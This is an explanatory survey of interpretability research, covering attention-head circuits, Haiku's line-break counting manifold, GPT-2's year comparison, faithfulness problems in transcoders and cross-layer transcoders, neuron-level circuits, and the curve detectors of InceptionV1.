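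The opposite problem is attention superposition, in which the model spreads one behaviour over several heads so that no single head can be understood alone. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call it a research priority for Anthropic, partly because it had occurred in a toy model. If it is common, feature pairs computed one head at a time could be misleading. Luger and colleagues suspect that it occurs in real language models but know of no confirmed example. They add that a head with several behaviours needn't involve superposition. A head can write in many directions, so later layers can separate its behaviours using its output alone, whereas a neuron writes along only one direction and its meanings can be distinguished only with the help of other neurons.

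Transcoders provide smaller, more readable units for the MLPs. Nobody has an equally good replacement for attention heads, partly because even a head with a single purpose may match many independent directions. One approach, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), is to find small subspaces in which a head's queries and keys match on a recognisable property, such as a semantic category, and to attribute the attention score to those subspaces. Many more heads can also now be inspected. By June 2026, Lin and Chanin (2026) had announced pages for more than 36,000 heads across 37 models in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

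### Counting characters along a curve

The head that measures line width is part of the most fully explained attention circuit in Haiku. Much of the text in Haiku's training data, such as source code and old emails, has lines of limited width. Predicting where a line ends requires the line's current length, its maximum length and the length of the next word, but tokens carry no explicit character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Haiku solves this problem.

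In the main example, lines can have at most 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, so Haiku writes it.

The attribution graph contains features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current one. Together these activate features for the distance to the limit, which combine with features for "aluminum" to predict the line break. Ten features represent the position in the line, and usually two are active at a time. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. The ranges get wider further along the line.

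Such overlapping ranges suggested that the features might be marking points along a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream over many tokens at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among the 150 averages, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. Rebuilding the averages from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the features. (A smooth curve of this kind is a one-dimensional manifold, hence the title.)

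The model stores the count along a curve, but a linear probe would not have revealed that shape. A probe that predicts the count as a single number explains 98.5 percent of its variance because the count is easy to read from the curve. That result could be mistaken for evidence that the model stores the count along a straight line.

To show that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues set the six-dimensional part of the stream to zero in an early layer. This clearly harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. They then changed the apparent count in the aluminum prompt. If a is the activity and μ_c is the average activity at count c, they replaced

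a → a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

at the last two tokens (with a slightly lower count at the first of them) in three early layers. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

The model builds the character count mainly with attention heads in its first two layers. A head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention remaining on the line break therefore roughly measures how many tokens have passed. At about four characters per token, this gives an estimate of the count, which the head's output adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads switch at different distances from the line break. Five heads in the first layer explained 93 percent of the variance in the count, and eleven heads across two layers explained 97 percent. Each first-layer head's output lies almost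 on a straight line, so the curve appears only when the outputs are added together.

### Comparing the count with the width

Line breaks carry features for the width of the line they end, and these features lie along a similar curve. A later head has to compare a count i, in the query, with a width k, in the key. If the model stored each as a single number, the head's score would be proportional to i × k. That product keeps growing as either number grows and has no peak where the two are close.

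On a curve, the comparison becomes possible. As a simplification, suppose that counts and widths both lie on a circle, with i at an angle of ωi and k at ωk. The QK circuit can turn one circle relative to the other by ωd. The score is then proportional to

cos(ω(k − i − d))

The cosine is largest when exactly d characters remain, whatever the width of the line. At 2 degrees per character and d = 5, it is 1 with 5 characters remaining, 0.99 with 8 and 0.64 with 30. The peak is in the right place but far too broad to tell 5 from 8. A curve that bends through more dimensions can separate nearby counts better, which is probably why Haiku uses about six dimensions.

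The real heads, called boundary heads, work in a very similar way. Gurnee and colleagues found that the residual-stream directions for a count and for the same width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's QK circuit transformed these directions, the similarity reached almost 1, and each count best matched a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

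A single boundary head gives about the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17, so Haiku uses three in the same layer, each with a different offset. Their sum distinguishes distances that a single head can't. The heads share this behaviour, but Luger and colleagues don't count it as attention superposition, because each head can be understood by itself.

### Will the next word fit?

In the late layers, the model combines the number of characters remaining, r, with the length of the next word, n. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents the two in nearly perpendicular subspaces. In the simplest version, r would lie along one axis and n along another, and the model should break the line when

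n − r > 0

For "aluminum" this is 10 − 8 = 2, and for "tin" it is 5 − 8 = −3. A straight boundary separates the pairs that fit from those that don't, so a single feature with a threshold can distinguish them. An inequality like this one needs no intermediate step, unlike the exact sums in addition.

On real text, a boundary derived from the average vectors predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. That is good for a classifier with three dimensions, but it still made errors, some of them because Haiku mispredicted the next word. Gurnee and colleagues also didn't work out how the model handles words of several tokens, or how it chooses a line width when the previous lines differ in length.

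The researchers used their knowledge of the circuit to build something like an optical illusion for the model. In records of changes to source code, the characters "@@" mark a place where a line count might sensibly restart, and some of the counting heads attend to them. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the lines, drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted a prediction that previously had a probability of 0.79. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that had a severe effect were mostly symbols from code, and strings that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is strong evidence for the circuit's role, because the error followed from how the heads behave on other text.

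### The same circuit as features and as geometry

We can describe what the boundary heads compute using either features or geometry. The feature description gives each head a table of interactions between position features and width features. With ten of each, the table would have 100 numbers per head, or 300 for three heads. In the geometric description, each head shifts one curve along the other by a certain distance. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions true, and call the extra effort of the longer one a "complexity tax".

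As in the dispute over how models add numbers, finding features for separate ranges doesn't show that the model itself works with separate categories. Researchers could check this for line breaks because they could label every token with its exact count and look at the shape of the averages.

The features were still needed to find the circuit. Gurnee and colleagues first tried using only probes and patching, and made little progress. They didn't know to treat line width and character count as separate quantities, that the width was present only at the line breaks, or that a one-dimensional probe was the wrong tool. They found the comparison by looking at pairs of features. In one head, the top pair consisted of a feature for "previous line 40–60 characters long" and one for "current count 35–50".

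Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into much the same ranges, though some features also depended on the width of the line. The features' labels were less reliable. Dozens of features looked only vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers measured them on text with known widths. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports the same problem in other models, where autoencoder features tracked the position in the line but automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

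Geometric analysis also requires a quantity that researchers can name and vary. Character counts are ideal, and table rows and columns, which Haiku represents similarly, are nearly as good. It is much less clear what researchers would vary to draw the curve for "correct answer", or for the choice of "aluminum" as the next word. Gurnee and colleagues used only features to analyse the parts of the line-break circuit that deal with meaning.

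## Comparing years and toy problems: checking traced circuits against known mechanisms

Researchers could check the line-break circuit in Haiku because they knew the exact character count at every token. Most attribution graphs lack such a check, and they describe a replacement model in which transcoder features stand in for the MLPs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement to a model organism in biology. An attribution graph explains the original model only where the replacement is faithful to it, just as a result from mice holds for people only where the two work alike.

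Researchers can test this by tracing a circuit for a task whose mechanism is already known from other work. Three groups have analysed how GPT-2 compares years, using different units, which allows a partial check. Toy models allow a stricter check because their algorithm is known exactly.

### Which years come after 1732?

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran 10,000 prompts of this form with different nouns and years. For a start year ending in Y, they measured

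probability difference = (sum of p_y for y > Y) − (sum of p_y for y ≤ Y)

where p_y is the probability of the two-digit ending y. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 averaged 0.817.

They traced the circuit with path patching, which Wang and colleagues had introduced to study how GPT-2 chooses names. The corrupted prompts used a start year ending in 01. On these prompts, a component that normally makes years after 32 more likely will do the same for nearly all years, including wrong ones such as 15, so patching a component that matters produces a visible error.

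The circuit contains seven attention heads and the last four MLPs. The heads attend from the end of the prompt to "32" and raise the logit of 32 at the end position. The MLPs convert this signal into a preference for later years. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years after 32, MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after it, and MLP 8 acts mostly through the other three MLPs. When everything outside the circuit received the corrupted prompts, the probability difference was still 0.727, about 89 percent of the full model's. When the circuit received the corrupted prompts and the rest of the model received the normal ones, the difference fell to −0.366.

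Hanna and colleagues then looked at the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10. Patching most of them had almost no effect. None of the important neurons can compare years by itself, because a neuron's output is a single number multiplied by a fixed vector, so it always raises the same end years by a larger or smaller amount. For example, a neuron that raises every end year above 40 helps when the start year is 1740, but when the start year is 1760 it still raises 50, which is too early. The summed effects of the ten most important neurons give roughly the right cutoff, and adding more neurons sharpens it.

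The same circuit also handles some other prompts, such as one about the price range of a luxury good, where it recovered 88.9 percent of the model's performance. But it also causes mistakes when a prompt gives the year a war ended and asks when it started. GPT-2 uses the same circuit there and still predicts a later year.

Hanna and colleagues couldn't tell whether the MLPs perform a general comparison or have stored which years follow each start year. The MLPs' input represents the start years in numerical order, which would suit a general comparison, but removing the dimensions that carry this order had little effect.

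### The same task in features

Dunefsky and colleagues traced this task with transcoders and found features in MLP 10 that received their input through head 1 of layer 9, one of the seven heads in the earlier circuit. They also followed the connections that don't depend on the prompt back through this head and reached first-layer features for two-digit numbers. Such numbers make up only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

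The most important features in MLP 10 are active for start years in a certain range and raise the years that follow. To compare them with neurons, the researchers ranked both by how much their activity varied across 100 start years, kept the top k and set the rest to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, but it took far more neurons to do the same. Performance dropped sharply when they included the 24th feature, which raises all years by about the same amount. Even without this feature, the transcoder didn't recover the full performance of the original.

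*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, repeats the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The researchers trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. They built an attribution graph for one prompt, about a war that started in 1711, and then measured how the graph's most influential features affect the logits for about 100 start years.

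The graph again runs from the start year to the end of the prompt, with many of the active features in later layers. Several features favour high numbers, but some of the most influential hardly respond to the start year. One of them mainly raises the logits for years above 60, so it raises 62 even when the start year is 1790. Others are very narrow, with one affecting the logits only for start years ending in 06 to 14 and another only for those ending in 11.

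Some features have no obvious counterpart in the earlier accounts. One promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it is active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another feature promotes multiples of five.

| | Hanna and colleagues | Dunefsky and colleagues | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Heads, MLPs and neurons | Transcoder features in MLP 10 | CLT features in all layers |
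| Basis for selection | Effect of patching, over many start years | Variation over 100 start years | Influence on one prompt (1711) |
| What the units do | Neurons favour different end years and add up to a cutoff | Features respond to a range of start years and raise later ones | Some features favour high numbers generally, others respond to a few start years |

In all three accounts, information about the start year reaches the end of the prompt, where many units in the late layers together favour later years. The accounts describe these units differently, and the CLT's narrow features look more like lookup-table entries than the neurons do.

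This doesn't show that the CLT is wrong, because Hanna and colleagues had left that possibility open. The choice of prompt also matters, because a feature active only for 11 can't appear in a graph for 1732 but has a good chance of appearing in one for 1711. However, CLT training favours features that are inactive on most inputs, as in the dispute over how Haiku adds, so the narrow features may be a product of the method. Studying GPT-2 can't settle the matter, since nobody knows its full algorithm.

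### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts from an algorithm with nothing left to discover. The original network receives a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −3, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 3. A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of them zeros, learned almost exactly these two features for each number.

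Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in about 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature for that input:

contribution to the output = p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

Here λ and b are learned numbers. If λ = 1 and b = 2, then when the input is p, the dot product p·x is 3, the ReLU gives 1 and the feature outputs p, which is correct. One active feature has replaced three, so the sparsity penalty is lower. But the original network processes p the same way as any other input.

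The error shows up when the input changes slightly. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the original network returns (1.1, 1, 1, 0, …). The memorising feature's activation becomes ReLU(3.1 − 2) = 1.1, so it returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0, …). A circuit diagram based on this feature would show each of the three inputs affecting all three outputs.

Features like this form only if the training data repeats an input and the training penalises active features. Both conditions hold for transcoders trained on ordinary text, which often repeats licences, quotations and other passages. Language models memorise some of these passages too, so a feature for one of them may be faithful to the model. You can't tell from the feature alone whether the model or the transcoder memorised the passage.

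Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each output changes with each input. At p, for the first three numbers, the two Jacobians are

original: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

memorising feature: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

They differ by 1 in six places, so the sum of squared differences is 6. Olah adds this sum to the training loss as a penalty:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

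Calculating whole Jacobians would take far too much compute for a large layer. During training, one can instead compare how the MLP and the transcoder respond to a small change in a random direction, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, this method removed the memorising feature but left some other features slightly distorted.

The Jacobian penalty may not work as well in a language model. A transcoder could satisfy it with features that have large weights but are barely active, which affect the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. An exact match may also be undesirable, because in a model with superposition, a neuron that helps to represent one feature also responds slightly to changes in others, and the transcoder would have to copy this interference. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence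 in its claims.

### A circuit that loses a step

In Olah's example the transcoder replaces a single layer. A CLT has another way to go wrong, because its features can write to layers beyond their own. The paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, demonstrates this with a network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

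Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Suppose a and c are true and b and d are false. Then e = 1, g = 1 and i = 1. If d were also true, g and h would both be 0, so i would be 0 too. So the network needs two steps, first the XORs and then the AND.

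The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. For the input just described, a single first-layer feature detects the exact combination of a, b, c and d, then writes e and g to the first layer's output and i to the second layer's. The CLT therefore goes from the inputs to e and g in one step and from the inputs to i in another, whereas the original model computes i from e and g.

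The sparsity penalty encourages this. A faithful CLT would have three active features on this input, for e, g and i. If each has a strength of 1 and writes a vector of length 1, and the penalty is strength times length, their total penalty is 3. The shortcut feature writes all three values. The penalty concatenates its output vectors, giving a length of √(1² + 1² + 1²), so at a strength of 1 its penalty is about 1.73. The tanh function in the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use favours the shortcut even more, because it comes close to counting active features.

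The two circuits agree on every input but not on every intervention. Setting e to 0 in the original network changes i to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. In the CLT's circuit, i comes directly from the inputs, so it should stay at 1. An ordinary transcoder can't take this shortcut, because its first-layer features don't write to the second layer. The transcoders trained on this network recovered both steps.

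One proposed fix is to penalise a feature's output to each layer separately. The penalty for writing equally long vectors to n layers would then be n times the penalty for writing to one, instead of √n times.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

The researchers looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small, where the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way, the number stayed about the same across layers. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT's graphs came from features in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contributions built up steadily through the network.

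The two methods can also suggest different mechanisms. The MIT licence, a standard text included with a lot of software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Given the words up to "and/or", Gemma answers "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in lists. Suppressing the second group changed the answer to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The group was also active on 11 of 20 other lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control texts.

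The CLT graph had no counterpart to these verb features. It ran mostly from early features for particular tokens directly to the output, as if the model had memorised the text.

The evidence is preliminary, as stated in the paper's abstract. No one has a ground-truth circuit for the licence, so the CLT may be right and the per-layer transcoders may have added steps. The interventions make that less likely for the verb features, because suppressing those features changed the verb form on texts that Gemma couldn't have memorised. The interventions don't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is real.

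### Does an intervention settle it?

The usual reply to doubts about replacement models is that researchers test their graphs on the original model. For example, when researchers replaced Haiku's Texas features with California ones, Haiku itself, not the CLT, answered "Sacramento".

Such tests are strong evidence that a feature affects the answer, but weaker evidence about the route by which it does so. In the Boolean network, suppressing the shortcut feature would remove e and g from the first layer's output. The original network's i would then fall to 0, as the CLT predicts, even though the CLT has the wrong route. Intervening on e alone would expose the mistake, but a researcher with only the CLT's graph would have no reason to try it.

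The tests in the case studies are also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed whole groups of features, checked the direction of the effects, and intervened at whichever layer gave the largest effect. They therefore ran two broader tests.

In the first, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no real effect, or the reverse.

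The second test was more demanding. The researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, with attention patterns frozen in both, and compared how later activity shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, equivalent to an angle of about 37 degrees between them, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

The discrepancies compounded over later layers. Predictions of the shift's direction got worse gradually, but predictions of its size could end up badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model doesn't recompute layer normalisation after a change. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well. Their error was lower one layer later, but in the largest ones errors then built up slightly faster.

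A graph is thus a fairly good guide to which features affect one another and to effects a few layers away, but it is much less reliable for effects many layers away. This is a problem for explanations such as the rhyme circuit, whose main claim is about a long chain of effects.

### What error nodes can hide

Error nodes probably account for some of these discrepancies. They correct the transcoder's errors on the original prompt but stay fixed when researchers intervene. Suppose, for illustration, that an MLP's output along some direction is 10, with 7 from features and 3 from the error node. If an intervention halves both the MLP's real output and the features' contribution, the real output falls to 5, but the replacement's output falls only to 3.5 + 3 = 6.5.

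Error nodes also have no labels. One may stand for a concept missing from the dictionary, for the imprecise part of a known feature, or for several steps of computation. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Haiku for malware that searches for passwords, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal. The CLT probably did badly because the prompt looks so unlike its training data. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to understand how models respond to unusual attacks.

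Circuits built from sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty. Shi and colleagues discuss a well-known set of interpreted circuits with a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpreted part depended on a part nobody had interpreted.

A small error isn't proof of a faithful circuit either. The CLT in the Boolean example had no reconstruction error at all.

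### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid trained replacements by tracing circuits through MLP neurons. Researchers had considered neurons poorly suited to this, partly because earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after the second weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

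The researchers closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features by switching to RelP, the attribution method based on layer-wise relevance propagation. They tested it on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars". Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing the activity of all others with averages gave near-perfect faithfulness. Ablating those 200 instead removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form.

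They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the model. Small sets of neurons represented individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer. This supports the two-step account without relying on a transcoder, although the model tested was not Haiku.

These circuits have no reconstruction errors, and nothing in the method can memorise a training passage or merge two layers into one. RelP still approximates by treating attention patterns, normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as fixed while it assigns credit, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. But the researchers run the final tests on the original model.

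The main objection is that a small circuit can still be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues found both types of transcoder features substantially more interpretable than neurons by automated measures, even after setting weakly active neurons to zero. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

The year-comparison task also seemed to favour features, because Dunefsky and colleagues needed far fewer features than neurons. But they chose the neurons by how much their activity varied and set the rest to zero, whereas Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and replaced the rest with averages. Some of the apparent advantage of features may therefore come from how researchers selected and tested the neurons.

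### When several circuits pass the same test

Even when circuits are built from the model's own parts, the evidence may fit more than one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines small networks trained on toy tasks, for which researchers can list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error. A single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal activity perfectly under intervention.

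Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for something similar in pretrained language models. The questions had two steps. In one, the intermediate step is Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*, and the answer is Scar, the villain. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activity they had when the model was asked only for the main character. In most cases the model then gave the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect.

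Twelve neurons have 2¹², or 4,096, possible subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them. The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. Often, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Questions where the full group changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that did so |
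|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

These subsets were more common when the model's original answer had lower confidence. Yavuz treats that result as exploratory because the cutoff between confident and unconfident answers was chosen after some of the data had been seen.

Separate subsets can both be part of the same mechanism. A model may use both at once, or one may take over only when the other fails, as GPT-2's backup heads do. A full account would include both in either case, so finding one subset and confirming that it changes the answer doesn't show that it is the whole mechanism.

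Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass several common tests without carrying information specific to the question. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct option's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activity with their activity from other capital questions, the lead barely changed, because that activity was nearly constant from question to question. The model needed these neurons to answer, but they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital.

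## Detecting curves: a circuit in the convolutional network InceptionV1

Another way to check an account of a circuit is to build a copy by hand and see whether it behaves like the original. Researchers at OpenAI did this for a group of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. They described the work in the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* that began with *Zoom In*.

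InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it processes an image by sliding filters, which are small grids of weights, over it. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have the rows (−1, −1, −1), (2, 2, 2) and (−1, −1, −1), and an image might have lines with the value 1 on a background of 0. The sum is 6 where the filter's middle row lies on a horizontal line, and −3 where its top or bottom row does. On a vertical line or in a plain area, the weights cancel and the sum is 0. A ReLU then turns the −3 into 0, so only the horizontal lines remain.

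A filter's output is a new grid called a channel, in this case a map of horizontal lines. Each layer has many filters, and each filter in the next layer takes all of their channels as input. As Rabiza (2024) explains in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, pooling layers merge neighbouring outputs, which shrinks the grid, and the last layers turn the result into a probability for each class. Researchers often call a channel a neuron, because its filter applies the same weights at every position. InceptionV1 splits each layer after the first three into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, such as 3×3 and 5×5, and then joins their outputs.

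### Do these neurons detect curves?

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten neurons in the fifth layer, mixed3b. Each appears to respond to curves in a different orientation. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether neurons represent anything recognisable. Most accepted that first-layer neurons detect edges, but many doubted reports of neurons for eyes or cars. Curves are more complex than edges but simpler than eyes or cars. They are also easy to draw, and only a few layers separate these neurons from the pixels.

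The Circuits thread offers several kinds of evidence, each of which rules out a different mistake:

| Evidence | What the researchers did | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Adjusted an image's pixels to make the neuron as active as possible | The neuron responds to something that merely tends to occur alongside curves |
| Dataset images | Looked at photographs that activate the neuron to different degrees | The neuron behaves differently on real photographs |
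| Drawn curves | Varied the orientation, radius, fill and colour of simple drawings | The response depends on colour, texture or some other property of photographs |
| Tuning across orientations | Rotated images that activate one neuron and measured the others | The ten neurons detect unrelated shapes |
| Hand-written replacements | Set the weights of new curve detectors without training | The proposed algorithm is too vague or incomplete to detect curves |

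Feature visualisation of the curve-detecting neurons produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded varied images. The neurons therefore don't seem to have two equally strong triggers, but the method can't exclude a second, weaker one.

The researchers studied weaker triggers mainly in one neuron, 3b:379, which is active in only 11 percent of cases. The photographs that activated it most contained curves in the expected orientation. Those that activated it weakly tended to have curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle, and curves more than 45 degrees off gave the most negative values before the ReLU. Many of the top photographs showed clocks, but the neuron was responding to the curves in them rather than detecting clocks. The researchers established this by tracing what had contributed to its value before the ReLU, which is a weighted sum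 of activity in the previous layer.

Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how active the neuron was. His labels matched the neuron well when it was strongly active, but strong activity is rare, so the researchers weighted each level of activity by how often it occurs. An activity of 500 at one position in 1,000 then counts as much as an activity of 5 at one position in 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's output.

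Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors. They traced the neuron's input on images labelled as unrelated and found that many contained faint curves. Their explanation may well be right, but they are using the neuron to correct the labels that were supposed to test it.

Drawings avoid the problem because the researchers know what is in them. Simple drawn curves raised the activity of these neurons to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Corners also activated a neuron somewhat when one side lined up with part of the curve it detects, and the effect grew as the researchers rounded the corner off. Straight edges at a suitable angle partly activated the neurons. The neurons' responses were also fragile, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activity by several standard deviations.

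### Reading the weights

The main inputs to the curve detectors in mixed3b are line detectors and simpler curve detectors from earlier layers. A small invented example shows how a filter can combine lines into a curve. Suppose an earlier layer has three channels, for rising lines (/), level lines (—) and falling lines (\\). A detector for arches reads three neighbouring positions with these weights:

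| Input channel | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level line | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Falling line | −1 | 0 | +1 |

An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right, so its score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A level straight line scores 1. A bowl, or upside-down arch, falls on the left, is level in the middle and rises on the right, so it scores −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The positive weights follow the arch's tangents, the straight lines that touch it at successive points, and the negative weights suppress the opposite curve.

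Turning the arch upside down swaps left and right but leaves the slope of each line unchanged. Swapping the left and right columns of the table therefore gives a bowl detector. A quarter turn would put the three positions in a column and rotate each line by 90 degrees.

The trained weights show the same pattern. According to *Zoom In*, a 5×5 grid of weights links each early curve detector to each one in mixed3b. When the two have the same orientation, the grid contains a curve of strong positive weights surrounded by small negative or zero ones. When they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. If the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the curve that better matches the early detector. (These grids combine two successive sets of weights, a 1×1 filter and a 5×5 filter, and ignore a ReLU between them.)

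Curve detectors in the two layers before mixed3b also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The researchers call these responses echoes. The negative weights probably explain why the detectors in mixed3b don't have them.

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe how the weights rotate from one detector to the next. This rotational equivariance makes the circuit much easier to explain. If two layers each had ten evenly spaced curve detectors, 100 weight grids would connect them. But pairs with the same difference in angle would have the same grid, apart from its rotation, so only ten patterns would need explaining. The real network is less regular, and Olah and colleagues chose four detectors with especially clean weights and even spacing to illustrate the pattern.

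They also trained a similar network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, but it still learned curve detectors. The original network had learned rotated copies without this constraint, which had suggested that the new network would learn curve detectors too.

Researchers can trace the circuit back almost to the pixels. Filters for edges in different orientations feed early line detectors, which feed better line detectors and the first curve detectors. A change of colour across a line excites the line detectors, and a change along the line inhibits them. This fits with the curve detectors responding more strongly when the two sides of a curve have different colours. Short lines at right angles to a curve, like the marks around a clock face, also excite the curve detectors slightly, which remains unexplained. Cammarata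 and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that it might just be a side effect of a convenient way to build the detectors.

### Curve detectors written by hand

If the researchers understood the algorithm, they should have been able to write working weights themselves. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in a set of curve detectors. The construction has around 50,000 parameters.

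*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares these artificial detectors with the trained ones on the same drawn curves. The artificial detectors approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations but were less robust to colour and texture. The trained circuit also has many small weights whose role the researchers don't understand, and some of these may make it more robust.

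The researchers had seen the tangent pattern in the trained weights, so they did not have to rely on similar behaviour alone, which can mislead, as it did with the cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step. The hand-written network confirms that this pattern is enough to detect curves in simple drawings, but the detectors' behaviour on photographs depends partly on things the hand-written network leaves out.

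### Three claims about neural networks

*Zoom In* uses the curve detectors to support three general claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

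The evidence for meaningful features came mostly from careful studies of individual neurons. Besides curve detectors, these included neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. The team hadn't expected these, but they make sense as a way to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. But another neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so not every neuron has a single meaning. *Zoom In* allowed for this by defining features as directions rather than individual neurons.

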